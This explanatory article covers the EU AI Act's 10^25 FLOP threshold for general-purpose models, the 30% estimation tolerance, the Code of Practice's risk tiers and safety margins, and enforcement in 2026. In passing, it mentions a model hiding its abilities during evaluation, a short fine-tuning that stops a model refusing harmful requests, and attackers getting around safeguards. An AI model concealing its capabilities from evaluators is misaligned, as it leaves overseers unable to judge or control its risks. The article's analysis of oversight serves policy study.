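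The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Providers should generally include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the model |
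| Generating private training data, including data thrown away | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of existing models whose weights the new model takes over | Training of a parent model that the new model learns to imitate |
| | Failed experiments and the training of reward models |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains the model on the best 10, all 100 count.

The exemption for parent models leaves a gap. A developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and then 2 × 10²⁴ to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model would be far below the line, though it might have much of the large one's ability. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, although letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable.

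Compute used after release still counts toward the line, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model. A model that began with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP crosses the line once later training adds more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

### An estimate that may be wrong by 30%

Providers can estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chips' top speed and the average share of that speed in use. For many language models there is a shortcut:

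compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 24 trillion training tokens comes to

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (24 × 10¹²) = 1.008 × 10²⁵

which is 0.8% over the line. With 23.8 trillion tokens it would be just under.

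No provider has to be that precise. The guidelines accept any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The provider also has to document its assumptions and uncertainties. With an error that large, the true value for this model could be on either side:

| Estimate, in 10²⁵ FLOP | True value could be | Provider should notify |
|---|---|---|
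| 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.99 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.69 to 1.29 | no |
| 1.008 | 0.71 to 1.31 | yes |
| 1.43 | 1.00 to 1.86 | yes |

The Commission compares the provider's estimate directly with the line, so the 30% acts as a tolerance. An honest provider can therefore leave a model unreported even if its true compute is almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. A stricter rule would require notification once the estimate reaches 7.7 × 10²⁴, because from that point the provider can't rule out that the model is over the line. The guidelines instead ask providers below the line to keep monitoring their compute.

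The utilisation a company assumes can determine whether it has to notify the Commission. Suppose it trains a model on 10,000 H100 chips for 24 days. One of the Commission's examples uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, which would give an estimate of 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company assumes 40% utilisation instead, the estimate is 0.82 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, so it doesn't have to notify. Even if 50% was correct, the lower estimate is off by only 20%, within the permitted 30%.

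This imprecision matters little for safety, because a model trained with 30% more compute is unlikely to be much more dangerous. But a difference of that size can determine whether any of the extra duties apply to the provider.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, so the model with 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear as 1.0 × 10²⁵, which is exactly the line.

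The provider can argue in its notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, citing benchmark results or forecasts as evidence. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission also considers how far the model is above the compute line. The provider can't rely on safeguards as an argument, because someone still needs to check a dangerous model's safeguards even if they are good. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The duties end if the Commission accepts the argument, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

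A model below the line isn't automatically exempt either. The legal test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its impact. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP avoids only the presumption. The line is neither sound nor complete as a check on capabilities, so the rules let the Commission designate dangerous models it misses and let developers contest false alarms.

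### Models that someone else modifies

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission. If the company can't find out or estimate the training compute of an original that posed systemic risk, it applies a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

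The limit is relative because the same extra data takes more computation on a larger model. By the shortcut formula, a third of the original compute corresponds to a third of the original tokens. For an original trained on 24 trillion tokens, the limit is 8 trillion, whether the model has 7 billion parameters or 700 billion.

That is a great deal of data, and a model can become more dangerous with far less. For example, a short round of fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the limit and describes it as forward-looking. It also calls the one-third rule indicative, because the rule stands in for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

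### A predictable line that ages

Training compute is easy to calculate, and companies know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Applying a compute threshold doesn't require settling whether a biology test was too easy or whether the model was hiding its abilities. A company can therefore predict whether the rules will apply, and the authorities can check its figure against its records.

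But the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, and the line stays fixed while the most advanced models improve. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, the independent experts who led the drafting write that they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The line covered a handful of models when the EU passed the Act, and the experts cite estimates that hundreds will be above it within a few years.

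They suggest raising the line, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, using measures of capability, or limiting enforcement to risks specific to the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher line to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption.

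A higher line would remove many ordinary models from the rules, but it would also miss dangerous ones more often. If training methods become three times as efficient, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP can match one that used to take 1.2 × 10²⁵. That model may no longer be among the most advanced, as the Act's definition requires, but if it can help someone make a biological weapon, it is still dangerous. A low line with quick exemptions is probably safer than a high one if the authorities have enough staff to handle the requests.

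Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend the line when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. The Commission's questions and answers about the Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, still give the figure as 10²⁵.

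### A margin without a number

The Code of Practice gives providers one way to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with the Act and explain how they do so.

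Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, signatories define *risk tiers* for each systemic risk. The tiers describe levels of capability, though companies can add other measures such as risk estimates. They must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a company can't run out of thresholds as its models improve. (For some less central risks, a company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit them.)

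The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers didn't bring out everything the model can do.
- Safeguards may fail, or someone may get around them.

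Unlike the warehouse robot's sources of error, these aren't distances that a formula can add up. The Code gives no formula for the safety margin and sets no minimum.

Suppose two companies use the same test, scored from 0 to 100, and both set a tier at 60. The first expects its model to gain up to 8 points from new tools before the next assessment and thinks the test may miss 10 points of ability, so it treats the tier as reached at 42. The second allows 2 points for growth and 3 for errors, so it treats the tier as reached at 55. A model that scores 50 needs stronger safeguards at the first company but not at the second, yet both can say they applied a margin.

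The allowance for failing safeguards is harder to express in test-score points. A company that believes its filter stops 99% of attacks might plan for it to stop only 90%, which means assuming that ten times as many attacks get through. The amount by which this should lower the acceptable test score depends on how much harm each successful attack could do.

Anthropic's published policy gives no figure for its margin either, since the company dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024.

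### What follows from the margin

Measure 4.2 makes the result binding on signatories. They may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, signatories must make them acceptable before going ahead. They may have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment.

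Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must include

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision

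The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The company must update it if the argument no longer holds and, for its most capable models, generally every six months. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies have to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances.

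### Can anyone enforce it?

A safety margin with no fixed number can be adjusted to each risk. Assessments of manipulation and hacking are uncertain in different ways, so a single figure for both would make little sense. A fixed figure could also go out of date, as the compute line has. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, defends the decision to leave such details to a Code instead of setting them in law. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years.

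The drawback is that companies largely write the standard by which the AI Office judges them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Under Measure 7.2, providers do disclose one such decision, the margin, to the AI Office. But the Office may struggle to compare margins across companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological risk evaluations use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

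CSET considers the requirement to define the tiers in advance a safeguard, because it prevents a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a release. A company can still loosen a tier by updating its framework, but it must explain the change in a changelog, and the AI Office will see the change.

The AI Office would find it hard to prove that a margin of 5 points should have been 10. It would have a better case against a company that had no margin, ignored one of the three uncertainties or didn't follow its own method. The Code also mentions the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. If a company's earlier tests underestimated its models by 10 points on average, a margin of 5 would be hard to defend.

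The AI Office can also narrow companies' discretion through interpretation. Some company policies contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if its model adds little to the risk that other models already pose. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, in the AI Office's view, companies may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

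### What changed in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

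The EU also amended the AI Act that summer. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. The amendment delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred to revise the compute line separately from the wider simplification of EU digital rules.

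The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information sent on 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

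Paperwork can show whether a company has a safety margin, but testing whether the margin is large enough requires access to the model and people who know how to bring out the model's abilities. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the European Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, and the Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.
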